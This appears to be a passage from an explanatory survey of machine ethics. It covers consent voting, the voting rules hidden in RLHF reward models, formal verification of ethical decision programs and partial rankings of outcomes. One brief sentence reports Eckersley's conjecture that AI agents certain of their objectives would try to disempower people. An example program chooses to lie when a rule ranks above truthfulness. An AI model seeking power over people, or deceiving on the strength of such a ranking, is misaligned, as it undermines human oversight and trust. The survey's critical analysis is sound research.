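A vote can also determine which options are acceptable, rather than which one is best. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops a model of collective consent for this purpose. Each voter scores every option and gives a threshold above which they find an option acceptable. The model returns a set of options that society consents to, which may contain every option or none. A later procedure chooses from this set.

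Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

Their Approval-Weighted Veto Core handles the first two. A group of voters can block an option if none of them accepts it and

(size of the group) / (number of voters who accept the option) > 1 − (share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it).

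Suppose there are 100 voters and ten options. Eighty voters accept one option, and the other 20 reject it and rank it last. The left side is 20/80 = 0.25. All 20 prefer the other nine options, so the right side is 0.1 and they can block the option. A simple majority rule would have accepted it. If the 20 voters all ranked it third from last, the right side would be 0.3 and they could not block it. They could also fail to block it if they agreed on only a few better options, so the rule gives most protection to minorities who agree on many better options. An option that fewer than half the voters accept never passes, because the left side is then greater than 1.

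Dong and colleagues add a filter that uses head-to-head comparisons to exclude options when a clearly better one exists. If there are options that everyone accepts, only those remain. If the comparisons form a cycle, the options in it all pass or all fail, so the filter does not have to break the cycle.

The study tested these rules on five datasets. Its standard of minority protection is roughly that a united 20% of voters should be able to block the 20% of options they consider worst. In one dataset, people ranked four AI-generated responses to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of 319 cases, requiring only majority approval let through at least one response that violated the standard. The same happened in 37 of 60 simulated votes on kidney patients, but in none of 60 based on Moral Machine data. An earlier version of the veto rule met the standard but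 accepted options that most voters rejected, including in all 60 kidney votes and all 60 Moral Machine votes. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core met the standard without accepting options that most voters rejected.

Dong and colleagues had already proved that it would have neither, so the more informative result is how often a simple majority rule fails. The kidney and Moral Machine results also depend on approvals that the researchers inferred. In the kidney votes, for example, they counted a voter as approving every patient who received a positive score under that voter's estimated weights. The researchers therefore chose each voter's cutoff for approval, although the model is supposed to take that cutoff from the voters.

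The list of options matters here as much as it did for Sophie. Suppose someone adds nine copies of the option that the 20 voters rank last. The list now has 19 options, and the group prefers only nine of them to the copies. The right side of the formula rises from 0.1 to about 0.53, so the group can no longer block any of the ten identical options. Giving the copies a combined size of one option would solve this, but someone would again have to recognise them as copies.

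Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are honest, which is a safer assumption when the voters are moral theories than when they are people. In the earlier example with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, supporters of Theory 1 could falsely rank B above A. The Borda count would then select B, their second choice, instead of C, their last choice. Dong and colleagues leave open how well their own rules resist this kind of manipulation.

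## The voting rule inside training on human preferences

Companies that train chatbots ask many people which of two responses is better, and those people often disagree. Standard training combines their answers into one score for each response, so it settles the disagreements by a voting rule, even if nobody chose that rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that identifies this rule.

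### From comparisons to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two responses to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into predicted choices. If r(y) is the score of response y, the predicted probability that a rater prefers y to another response z is

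P(y preferred to z) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the best fit puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fit is the same whether the disagreement is noise, with each rater having a 60% chance of choosing A, or a real conflict between people, with 60% of raters always choosing A and the rest always choosing B.

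Adjusting the language model can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. With a β of 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. With a β of 10, it gives A 98% of the time.

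### Why the scores follow the Borda count

If developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any score regardless of the others, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, which here is the average share of raters who prefer a response to the alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated this result for RLHF, but its central equation goes back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

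The proof is short. Raise the score of one response, y, very slightly and leave the others alone. This improves the fit if the formula predicts too few wins for y, and worsens it if the formula predicts too many. At the best fit the two must therefore be equal:

actual average win rate of y = average over z of 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The left side is y's Borda count. The right side is the same increasing function of the score r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

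Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, so a response that few people object to can beat one backed by a narrower majority. Critics say it favours bland answers. However, it does not always choose the most broadly acceptable option. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three queries in which one option comes second every time and has the highest total utility, but the Borda count selects one that comes first twice and last once.

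Developers can change the voting rule without changing the formula. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority's answer for each pair of responses. This leads to Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. A 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, so a response that 51% of raters prefer to every alternative comes first even if the other 49% rank it last.

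### Near-duplicate responses

Splitting one option into two can change the Borda winner, as it did when Sophie could flip the trolley switch either left or right. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so this problem arises naturally in their training data.

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer A to B. Now add B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| | 60 raters | 40 raters | Borda points |
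|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | first | last | 120 |
| **B** | second | first | 140 |
| **B′** | last | second | 40 |

B now wins, although 60% of raters still rank A first. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.3 ahead of A, which predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

This example depends on raters noticing that B′ is worse. If they chose between B and B′ at random, each would get 90 points and A would still win with 120. But with three different responses, even a perfect copy can change the winner. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B to A, 90% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. B wins by 135 points to 130. A perfect copy of C adds 90 points to A and 75 to B, so A wins by 220 to 210, although most raters still prefer B to each of the other responses.

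Copeland's rule picks A in the first example and B in the second, with or without the copy. But a copy can change its result in other cases. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie. Adding a copy of C gives B an extra win and puts B first.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates. They also demonstrate this using GPT-4o mini, which wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model gave romance the highest average score with the original descriptions, but art came first after they added near-duplicates.

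Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are more similar to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-duplicates then split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In the Paris test, this kept the scores of all three topics nearly unchanged. But the method needs a measure of similarity, and one based on text could treat two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" as near-duplicates, even though they give opposite advice. Procaccia and colleagues add that their test does not show how common the problem is in practice.

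### Losing a unanimous preference

A real reward model calculates every response's score from features of the text, using one shared set of parameters. This lets it score responses that no rater has seen, but because it cannot set each score separately, it can violate even the weak Pareto principle. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank one response above another when every rater prefers the second, even if the raters have compared every pair.

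For example, suppose 60% of raters like formal responses and 40% like casual ones. All of them prefer accurate responses, but they care more about style. In half of the comparisons, one response is one step more formal and the two are equally accurate. In the other half, one response is two steps more formal and one step more accurate. The same 60% choose the more formal response each time.

The first half of the data gives formality a weight of 0.41 per step. At that weight, a difference of two steps should produce a majority of 69%. The actual majority is 60%, so the best fit offsets the excess by giving accuracy a weight of −0.41. The reward model will then score the less accurate of two equally formal responses higher, although no rater would choose it. Comparisons that differ only in accuracy would help, but if they make up just 1% of the data, the weight on accuracy is still about −0.18.

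Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the theorem to more flexible reward models. They also found that reweighting the training objective can restore unanimous preferences, so developers could repair this failure.

Describing each response in more detail does not remove every conflict. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as if they were the same, and the second from disagreements that no set of scores can express, such as a two-to-one majority cycle among three responses. In that cycle, the error is all of the first kind if the model cannot tell two of the responses apart, and all of the second kind if it can distinguish all three. The total error is the same in both cases because the best fit gives the three responses equal scores.

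On three real datasets, Dong, Yu and Poupart found that more detail reduced the first kind of error and increased the second. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A reward model can in principle ignore extra detail, so this result is probably due more to how the models were fitted than to a limit on the best possible fit.

### What comparisons leave out

Like a ranking, a comparison does not show how strong a preference is. Suppose 60 raters would each gain 1 point if the model gave response A instead of response B, and 40 would each gain 5 points if it gave B. B does more good, by 200 points to 60. If the 40 would gain only 1 point each, A does more good. In both cases, if all the raters choose the response that is better for them, the data show 60 choices for A and 40 for B.

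Researchers measure the possible loss as distortion, which is the highest average welfare available divided by the average welfare that the trained model delivers, in the worst case that fits the data. Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved for raters who each follow the Bradley–Terry formula. With standard training and no penalty for moving away from the original model, distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η², where η measures how reliably raters choose the response they prefer.

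More reliable raters allow larger losses because their answers reveal less about how strong their preferences are. A rater with only a weak preference will sometimes choose the other response, so inconsistent answers contain information about strength that perfectly consistent answers lack.

If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below η/2 when η is large. One comparison per rater also cannot distinguish a population indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some assumptions about the population, two comparisons per rater are enough. Researchers have also used the time a rater takes to answer as a sign of preference strength.

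### Training directly on preferences

Developers can also leave out the reward model. Nash learning from human feedback, which shares only a name with the Nash bargaining solution, treats training as a game between two language models. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the share of raters who prefer its response to the other's. Training aims for an equilibrium of this game.

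For a single prompt, and without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the available responses that does at least as well, on average, as any other set. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) connects maximal lotteries to language model training. If one response beats all the others head to head, it gets a probability of 100%. If three responses form a cycle with equal majorities, each gets a third. In both of the near-duplicate examples above, the lottery always picks the majority's favourite, with or without the copy. Perfect copies never affect the lottery, but near-copies sometimes can.

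Nash learning also achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about η/2. But this guarantee covers average welfare and does little for minorities. When 60% of raters prefer A to B, the maximal lottery always gives A, while standard training with a β of 1 would still give B 40% of the time.

### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide large losses for particular people. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each rater gains or loses from a trained model. They assume that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of features, such as formality and accuracy. A model's impact is a list of numbers showing how far its choices favour each feature, averaged over the situations in which it will be used. Suppose the impact is 0.2 for formality and 0.1 for accuracy. Someone who gives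 both features a weight of 1 has a welfare of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Someone who gives formality a weight of −1 and accuracy a weight of 1 has a welfare of −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which is worse than if the model chose at random.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled comparisons has the same impact as a lottery in which the model answers each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked rater. The proof, like that of the Borda theorem, uses an equation that matches predicted averages to actual ones, so training and the lottery are equivalent over all questions together but can differ on any one of them. The result also assumes that the questions in training resemble those in use, and that the model chooses with the probabilities the formula predicts. A model that developers have pushed to give answer A 98% of the time, for example, no longer behaves like a randomly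 picked rater.

Raters can gain influence in this lottery by exaggerating. Someone who mildly prefers formal responses has more effect by always choosing them than by answering naturally. If every rater is already perfectly consistent, nobody gains by misreporting. However, picking raters at random can lose nearly all the available welfare when a small group cares strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

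Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose maximising total welfare subject to a floor for each person, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested this on 2,387 people's judgments of chatbot responses. Standard training, the random-rater lottery and the model with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. A floor prevented such losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

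These welfare figures are only as accurate as the estimates of each person's preferences. The estimates correctly predicted about 88% of new choices between kidney patients and 75% of choices between chatbot responses, but only 60% in the Moral Machine data. On log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the Moral Machine estimates scored 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving each option a 50% chance every time. The welfare figures for that dataset therefore mean little.

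### Whether the theorems describe trained systems

RLHF has produced very capable chatbots, which is puzzling if it violates so many principles of voting. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) answer that the theorems showing these violations assume data unlike what RLHF normally uses. Usually at most one rater labels each pair of responses, so the result for a pair is 1 to 0 rather than, say, 60 to 40. They prove that with such data the reward model gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others.

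But the majority for each pair in this proof is a single rater. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response to each of nine others, and a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the nine pairs. The chance that all nine choose it is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. The theorem guarantees that the scores are consistent with the labels developers collected, which may differ from what most people prefer. Real reward models also tend to give similar responses similar scores, so single labels on many similar pairs probably act much like a divided vote on one pair. If so, the Borda result is again a reasonable approximation.

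Halpern and colleagues also acknowledge that real comparisons cover a tiny part of the possible responses, and that training on a reward model that satisfies a principle can still produce a language model that violates it. Some developers replace many of the raters' judgments with a written list of principles, often called a constitution. This moves the problem to the people who decide what the list contains and what to do when its principles conflict.

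In an ethics evaluation, the theorems are more useful for deciding what to check than for describing a particular chatbot. An evaluator can use them to identify the rule that settles disagreements and look for its known failures. If the developer pooled all the labels, the main concerns are near-duplicates and overruled majorities. If the developer kept only majority labels, the evaluator should check what happened to minorities. The evaluator would also need to know how many raters judged each pair and how far the developer pushed the language model toward high scores.

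As with the Moral Machine, it also matters who the raters were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not represent society's preferences.

Evaluators can test for some of the failures directly. With access to the reward model, they can collect pairs on which all raters agree and count how often the model's scores reverse the raters' preference. Testing the effect of near-duplicates, as Procaccia and colleagues did with Paris, requires retraining the reward model on altered data, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's help.

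## Hard rules, partial rankings and formal proof

A reward model scores every response, so any two responses can be ranked. Some ethical requirements don't fit this format. "Do not discriminate" rules out certain options instead of scoring them, and some pairs of options may have no correct ranking. Several frameworks therefore forbid options, permit them, or leave them unranked. This gives designers less ability to weigh what is at stake, but people can read the rules, and a computer can sometimes prove that a system obeys them.

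### Rules in order of priority

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a short program that chooses between actions using a ranked list of ethical properties. Each property has a violation predicate, a test that returns 1 if an action violates the property and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example list, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. To compare two actions, the program counts each action's violations at the highest priority. It chooses the action with fewer violations, and if the counts are equal, it moves down to the next priority.

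In their main example, an attacker asks where someone is.

| | Protection of life (100) | Truthfulness (50) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell the truth** | violated | satisfied |
| **Give false information** | satisfied | violated |

The two actions already differ at priority 100, so the program chooses to lie. Nobody had to write an exception that permits lying to save a life. The program can also report that the lie violated truthfulness.

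Only the order of the priorities matters, so the designer doesn't need a common unit for life and truthfulness. The drawback is that one violation at a higher priority outweighs any number of violations below it. An action that breaks the rules on autonomy, manipulation, truthfulness, privacy and commitments still ranks above an action whose only violation is causing serious harm.

The yes-or-no predicates make this problem worse. The first property covers "substantial danger to human life", so someone has to decide how much danger is substantial. If the threshold is a 1% risk of death, the program will deceive and manipulate people to avoid a 1.1% risk, but a 0.9% risk doesn't count against an action at all. The top rule prevails simply because of its rank, whereas fanaticism under maximising expected choiceworthiness requires very large numbers.

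The program also cannot always choose between two actions. Whichever door the firefighting robot from the first section chooses, it leaves someone in danger behind the other, so both choices violate protection of life. The program counts violated properties rather than victims, so the doors tie at priority 100. If they also tie on every other property, the program reports that its rules do not determine which door to choose. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a human could then decide, or that designers could add properties or a non-ethical goal. They argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

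But a trivial difference can break such a tie. Suppose going left would require the robot to send video of a private flat to the control room. The robot would then go right because of the privacy rule, even though the choice is between one life and an expected two.

Designers can also mark a property as hard, which means that an action violating it ranks below any action that violates no hard property. Drechsler and Plump do this for non-discrimination, and their example weighs discrimination against a minor inconvenience. But their code checks hard properties before priorities, so it would rank an action that endangers someone's life above a discriminatory action that endangers nobody. Marking protection of life as hard too would change this, because the code uses priorities when both actions violate a hard property.

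### What a formal proof covers

Explicit rules make formal verification possible. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a system has every property listed in its specification. The proof covers every situation in the model, not only those that someone tests.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) verified a decision-making program of this kind in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. An earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applies the approach to an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A planner offers three routes and lists what each one puts at risk. These risks are ranked, and a higher rank means a worse risk.

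| Route | Risks (rank) |
|---|---|
| **Turn left** | damage to the aircraft (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
| **Turn right** | damage to the aircraft (1), hitting a member of staff (3) |
| **Continue straight on** | hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The program prefers the route whose worst risk has the lowest rank, so it turns left.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the program chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". They used model checking, in which a computer explores every possible course of events in a model. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes three versions of the check. One left the plans unnamed and tried every combination of violated concerns. With four concerns, each plan has 16 possible combinations, so three plans produce 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cases, which a computer can easily check. Another version varied which plans were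 available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in. The third varied whether the plans succeeded.

The phrase "to the best of its beliefs" is an important limit on the theorem. If the sensors miss the member of staff, the planner lists only damage to the aircraft as a risk of turning right, so the program turns right and may hit the person. The theorem still holds, because turning right was the best plan given the program's beliefs.

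The proof also relies on the ranks being correct. The earlier paper's code for the brake failure lists them in the opposite order from its text, presumably by mistake, with damage to the aircraft at 4 and hitting a manned aircraft at 1. Under the paper's definition, these ranks would favour continuing straight toward the manned aircraft. A proof that the program always picks the best-ranked plan would not detect the error.

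Even ranks or scores that look sensible can have bad consequences. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. Its designers score people's safety at 10 and people leaving the house at −1, since leaving is normally a nuisance. The home follows the principle of double effect, which requires that the good consequences outweigh the bad and that the agent intend nothing bad. In a fire, the home would have to intend that people leave, as the means to their safety. Because leaving is scored as bad, the principle forbids the evacuation.

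Dennis therefore recommends further checks, such as whether safety overrides other concerns and whether the system makes the right choice in specific scenarios. In a later paper, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting stakeholders' values does not by itself guarantee that such a system is correct. People can approve each number in the smart home without noticing what the numbers imply together.

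### Translating ethics into logic

Many specifications use deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. O(p) means that p is obligatory, so O(not p) means that p is forbidden. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so a specification can require that authorisation always come before a dangerous action. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) combines the two logics for research that studies people's mental health through their financial data. It takes its rules partly from an institutional ethics review.

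Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, apply the same combination to COMPAS, which estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. They wrote five properties for each system and checked them with Z3, an automated theorem prover. COMPAS failed three and the loan system failed two, so they conclude that neither is ethical. They checked decisions recorded in public datasets rather than the models themselves, and they do not present the results as findings about deployed systems.

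The results depend on which formula represents each property and which column of data represents each symbol in the formula. In several cases, these choices changed the property's meaning.

| Property in words | What the formula requires of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS must assess people without using race | everyone who is not African-American reoffended | failed |
| The loan system must not base decisions on gender | every applicant is a woman whose application failed | failed |
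| Rejected applicants can appeal | every rejected applicant was rejected | passed |

The formula in the first row means that if a person is not African-American, COMPAS performs an assessment. The algorithm counts an assessment as performed when the "is_recid" column equals 1, but in the COMPAS data this column records whether the person reoffended. The check therefore does not use COMPAS's scores.

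The second formula forbids the statement "if the applicant is a woman, the system approves the loan". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Forbidding the statement therefore requires every applicant to be a woman and the system to reject every application, a requirement that a perfectly fair lender could not meet.

In the third row, the algorithm counts people as able to appeal exactly when the system has rejected them, so the property holds by definition, whether or not the lender has an appeals process.

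The loan system also failed a more sensible test, which requires the same decision for any two applicants with similar incomes and credit scores. But a single pair with different decisions is enough to fail it, and both people in the pair could be men. To detect discrimination, a formula would have to compare decisions about people who differ only in gender. Priya and Rao define a property of this kind, counterfactual fairness, but none of these formulas makes that comparison.

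Z3 can correctly solve the formulas it is given even when they don't represent the intended question. Readers can find these mistakes because Priya and Rao published their formulas and the data behind each symbol. This is an advantage over a score from a model that nobody can inspect.

Other researchers verify a model of the agent instead of its past decisions. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith) classifies an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then uses model checking. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents one algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations and another that changes its policy to meet them.

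### Recognising manipulation

An if-then rule about income refers to something a bank records, but many ethical rules refer to things that are much harder to recognise. In another example from *Formal Raising*, an assistant can either steer a user with misleading emotional pressure or present the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The program correctly prefers the second option, but only because someone has already labelled the first as manipulative. It receives that label as a true-or-false value and does not process the conversation itself.

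If a classifier supplies these labels and misses 5% of manipulative messages, 50 out of every 1,000 such messages reach the program labelled as harmless. The program may then send them, even though it provably never prefers a message labelled manipulative to an otherwise equal one without that label. If the classifier is a language model, its labels may also depend on whose point of view the text takes, as the models' verdicts did in the forum study described earlier.

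Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this limit and compare it to hardware verification, where a proof covers the modelled design and its assumptions. They consider it unrealistic to verify everything inside a language model with current techniques, so they suggest verifying the parts around it, such as its use of tools and memory. A rule against sending payments without authorisation is easier to verify than a rule against manipulation, because software can record both the payment and the authorisation.

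Their larger aim is to use the rules during training, for instance by turning the program's verdicts into examples for a model to learn from. So far they have built the program that compares actions and outlined the rest. The guarantee would not extend to a model trained on verified examples, because the model could still behave differently in a new situation.

### Training agents to follow ranked norms

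*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple agents can learn to follow ranked norms. The benchmark has 98 small grid worlds based on trolley problems. An agent has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals, robots or the agent itself. A "morality chain" lists the norms in order of priority, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the agent follows them.

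The score is a weighted average in which a small improvement on one norm outweighs perfect performance on all lower-ranked norms. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. In one grid world, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it toward three others or pushes one bystander into its path. The scores below follow from the published formula.

| | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
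|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| **Divert the trolley** | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| **Push the bystander** | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm is the top-ranked norm, letting two more people die lowers the total score by only 0.002. A system can therefore score almost perfectly overall while failing completely on a lower-ranked norm, so an evaluator needs the separate score for each norm, which Rosen and colleagues also report.

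The table compares four trained agents with one that moves at random. The first trained agent received a reward only for finishing its task quickly and unharmed. The second received the same reward minus a penalty for violating norms. The other two had a limit on their violations, enforced by a standard method: PPO-Lagrangian for one and CPO for the other.

| Scenario | Task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Penalty | Random |
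|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch, minimising harm first | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Complex switch problem ("Switch7"), minimising harm first | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, avoiding personal harm first | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

The agent with the penalty scored highest in all 14 combinations of scenario and chain that Rosen and colleagues report. Random movement scored higher than the agent with only a task reward in 12 of them, and higher than PPO-Lagrangian in 13. Ranking the norms and limiting violations was therefore not enough to make an agent follow the ranking.

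The penalty agent's success is less impressive than it looks because its penalty used the same norms and weights as the final score, so the agent trained on the measure used to judge it. In the last row, random movement scored 0.955, so a high score there doesn't require skill at following norms. The penalty also turns the ranked list back into a weighted sum, the kind of score that ranked rules were supposed to replace.

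Rosen and colleagues note that their chains cannot represent a "tragic dilemma", in which two conflicting norms have equal force, because every norm must rank above or below every other.

### Rankings with gaps

A partial ranking can leave a tragic dilemma unresolved because it does not compare every pair of options. An uncompared pair is different from a tie. If two job offers are equally good, adding $10 to one makes it better, but someone torn between two very different careers will usually still be torn after the extra $10. By this test, the program in *Formal Raising* produces ties rather than uncompared pairs, because a single privacy violation was enough to settle the choice between the robot's doors.

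*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. The argument starts with population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Philosophers have found sets of plausible conditions that no complete ranking can satisfy. One of the simplest sets, from Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions. The following populations illustrate how they conflict. A welfare level of 4 or less means a life barely worth living.

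| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| **A** | 100 people at 100 |
| **B** | the same 100 people at 101, plus 9,900 people at 1 |
| **C** | 10,000 people at 3 |
| **D** | 10,000 people at 4 |

- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse. B is therefore at least as good as A.
- An equal population can be at least as good as an unequal one of the same size, even if the best-off lose a lot, provided that enough people gain. C is therefore at least as good as B.
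- If two equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better. D is therefore better than C.
- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living. If A is such a population, A is at least as good as D.

The first three conditions imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. The numbers are only examples, because the conditions guarantee that suitable populations exist but don't specify their sizes.

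Eckersley considers several responses to this problem. Learning the objective from people does not help if the result is still a complete ranking, because any such ranking breaks at least one condition. Trading off the conflicting goals, for example through a parliament of ethical theories, has the same problem. Designers could openly reject one condition, but Eckersley thinks this is irresponsible while there is so little agreement on which one. The remaining option is to make the objective uncertain or incomplete.

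A partial ranking can leave two populations uncompared even when a condition would require a comparison. Eckersley proves that leaving out just one comparison in the circle never resolves the conflict. If only A and D are left uncompared, the ranking still places D above C, C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, which together place D above A. At least two comparisons must therefore be left out. If A is uncompared with both B and D, it must also be uncompared with C, because ranking A against C either way would imply a ranking against B or D. The three large populations are then ranked against each other, but the small, happy one isn't ranked against any of them.

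Eckersley's other version assigns probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one condition, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1. If the circle has n steps, at least one condition must therefore have a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. With four conditions, the best possible result is a 25% chance of violating each.

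### How far the argument goes

The theorems are sound, but they do not show that a partial ranking is the best response. The fourth condition requires A to be at least as good as D, so a machine that declines to compare them neither contradicts the condition nor satisfies it. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction". Someone who rejects the fourth condition can keep the other three in full, while a partial ranking has to weaken at least two links. The case for the partial ranking therefore depends on the view that designers should not take sides in an unresolved dispute. People who think one condition is clearly false have little reason to accept a partial ranking.

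The theorem also applies to fewer decisions than Eckersley's conclusion covers. The first condition compares populations of different sizes, but the firefighting robot only chooses which existing people to help. Eckersley's better examples are systems that allocate medical resources, which can affect how long people live and how many children they have. He expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, fairness and well-being, but he doesn't prove this.

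Probabilities do not remove the difficulty by themselves. Suppose the machine gives a 25% chance to each of these rankings, from best to worst: DCBA, ADCB, BADC and CBAD. Each breaks one condition. Three of the four place B above A, three place C above B, three place D above C and three place A above D. If the machine follows the more probable view of each pair, it therefore produces the original circle again, now as a majority cycle like those in voting. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would produce a complete ranking and so avoid the circle, but that ranking would break one of the conditions.

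Eckersley suggests a rule under which the machine takes the action most likely to be best if that action's probability of being best exceeds the next highest by some margin, and otherwise asks a human. Each population here has a 25% chance of being best, so the machine would ask a human.

He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second claim is doubtful because money, computing power and control are useful for many different objectives, so an agent that is unsure which objective is correct could still want all three.

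### Judging a choice in hindsight

Another approach is to compare actions by considering how a person could defend each one after seeing its outcome. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this hypothetical retrospection. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that implements it.

Suppose you can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If you toss and lose, you can defend your choice because you had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you cannot similarly defend giving up that chance. So you should toss the coin, and you can reach this conclusion without deciding how many apples a holiday is worth.

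The program makes one argument for each possible outcome of each action. An outcome of another action defeats that argument only if, by at least one moral principle, the outcome is better and the action leading to it also had better prospects. The program chooses an action whose arguments all survive. If there is none, it chooses the action with the highest total probability of outcomes whose arguments survive.

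Kolker and colleagues test this on a library system that could recommend a useful book to a student before an exam, but only by using other students' borrowing records without their consent. The student has a 60% chance of using the recommended book, and a 70% chance of passing with it or 30% without it. A recommendation therefore raises the chance of passing from 30% to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. If only passing matters, the program recommends the book.

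There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out. If passing is worth 1 and their finding out is worth −5, the expected value of a recommendation falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29. This is just below the 0.30 from staying silent, so the program stays silent.

In the last test, finding out no longer counts, but a rule forbids the misuse of data. Every outcome of a recommendation breaks the rule, so no argument for it survives and its total is zero. The argument for silence survives if the student passes, but not if the student fails, because a recommendation would have given the student a better chance. Silence therefore wins with a total of 0.3. It would win even if the student had only a 1% chance of passing without the book, because 0.01 is still more than zero. The rule is therefore nearly absolute, although the procedure appears to weigh arguments from both sides.

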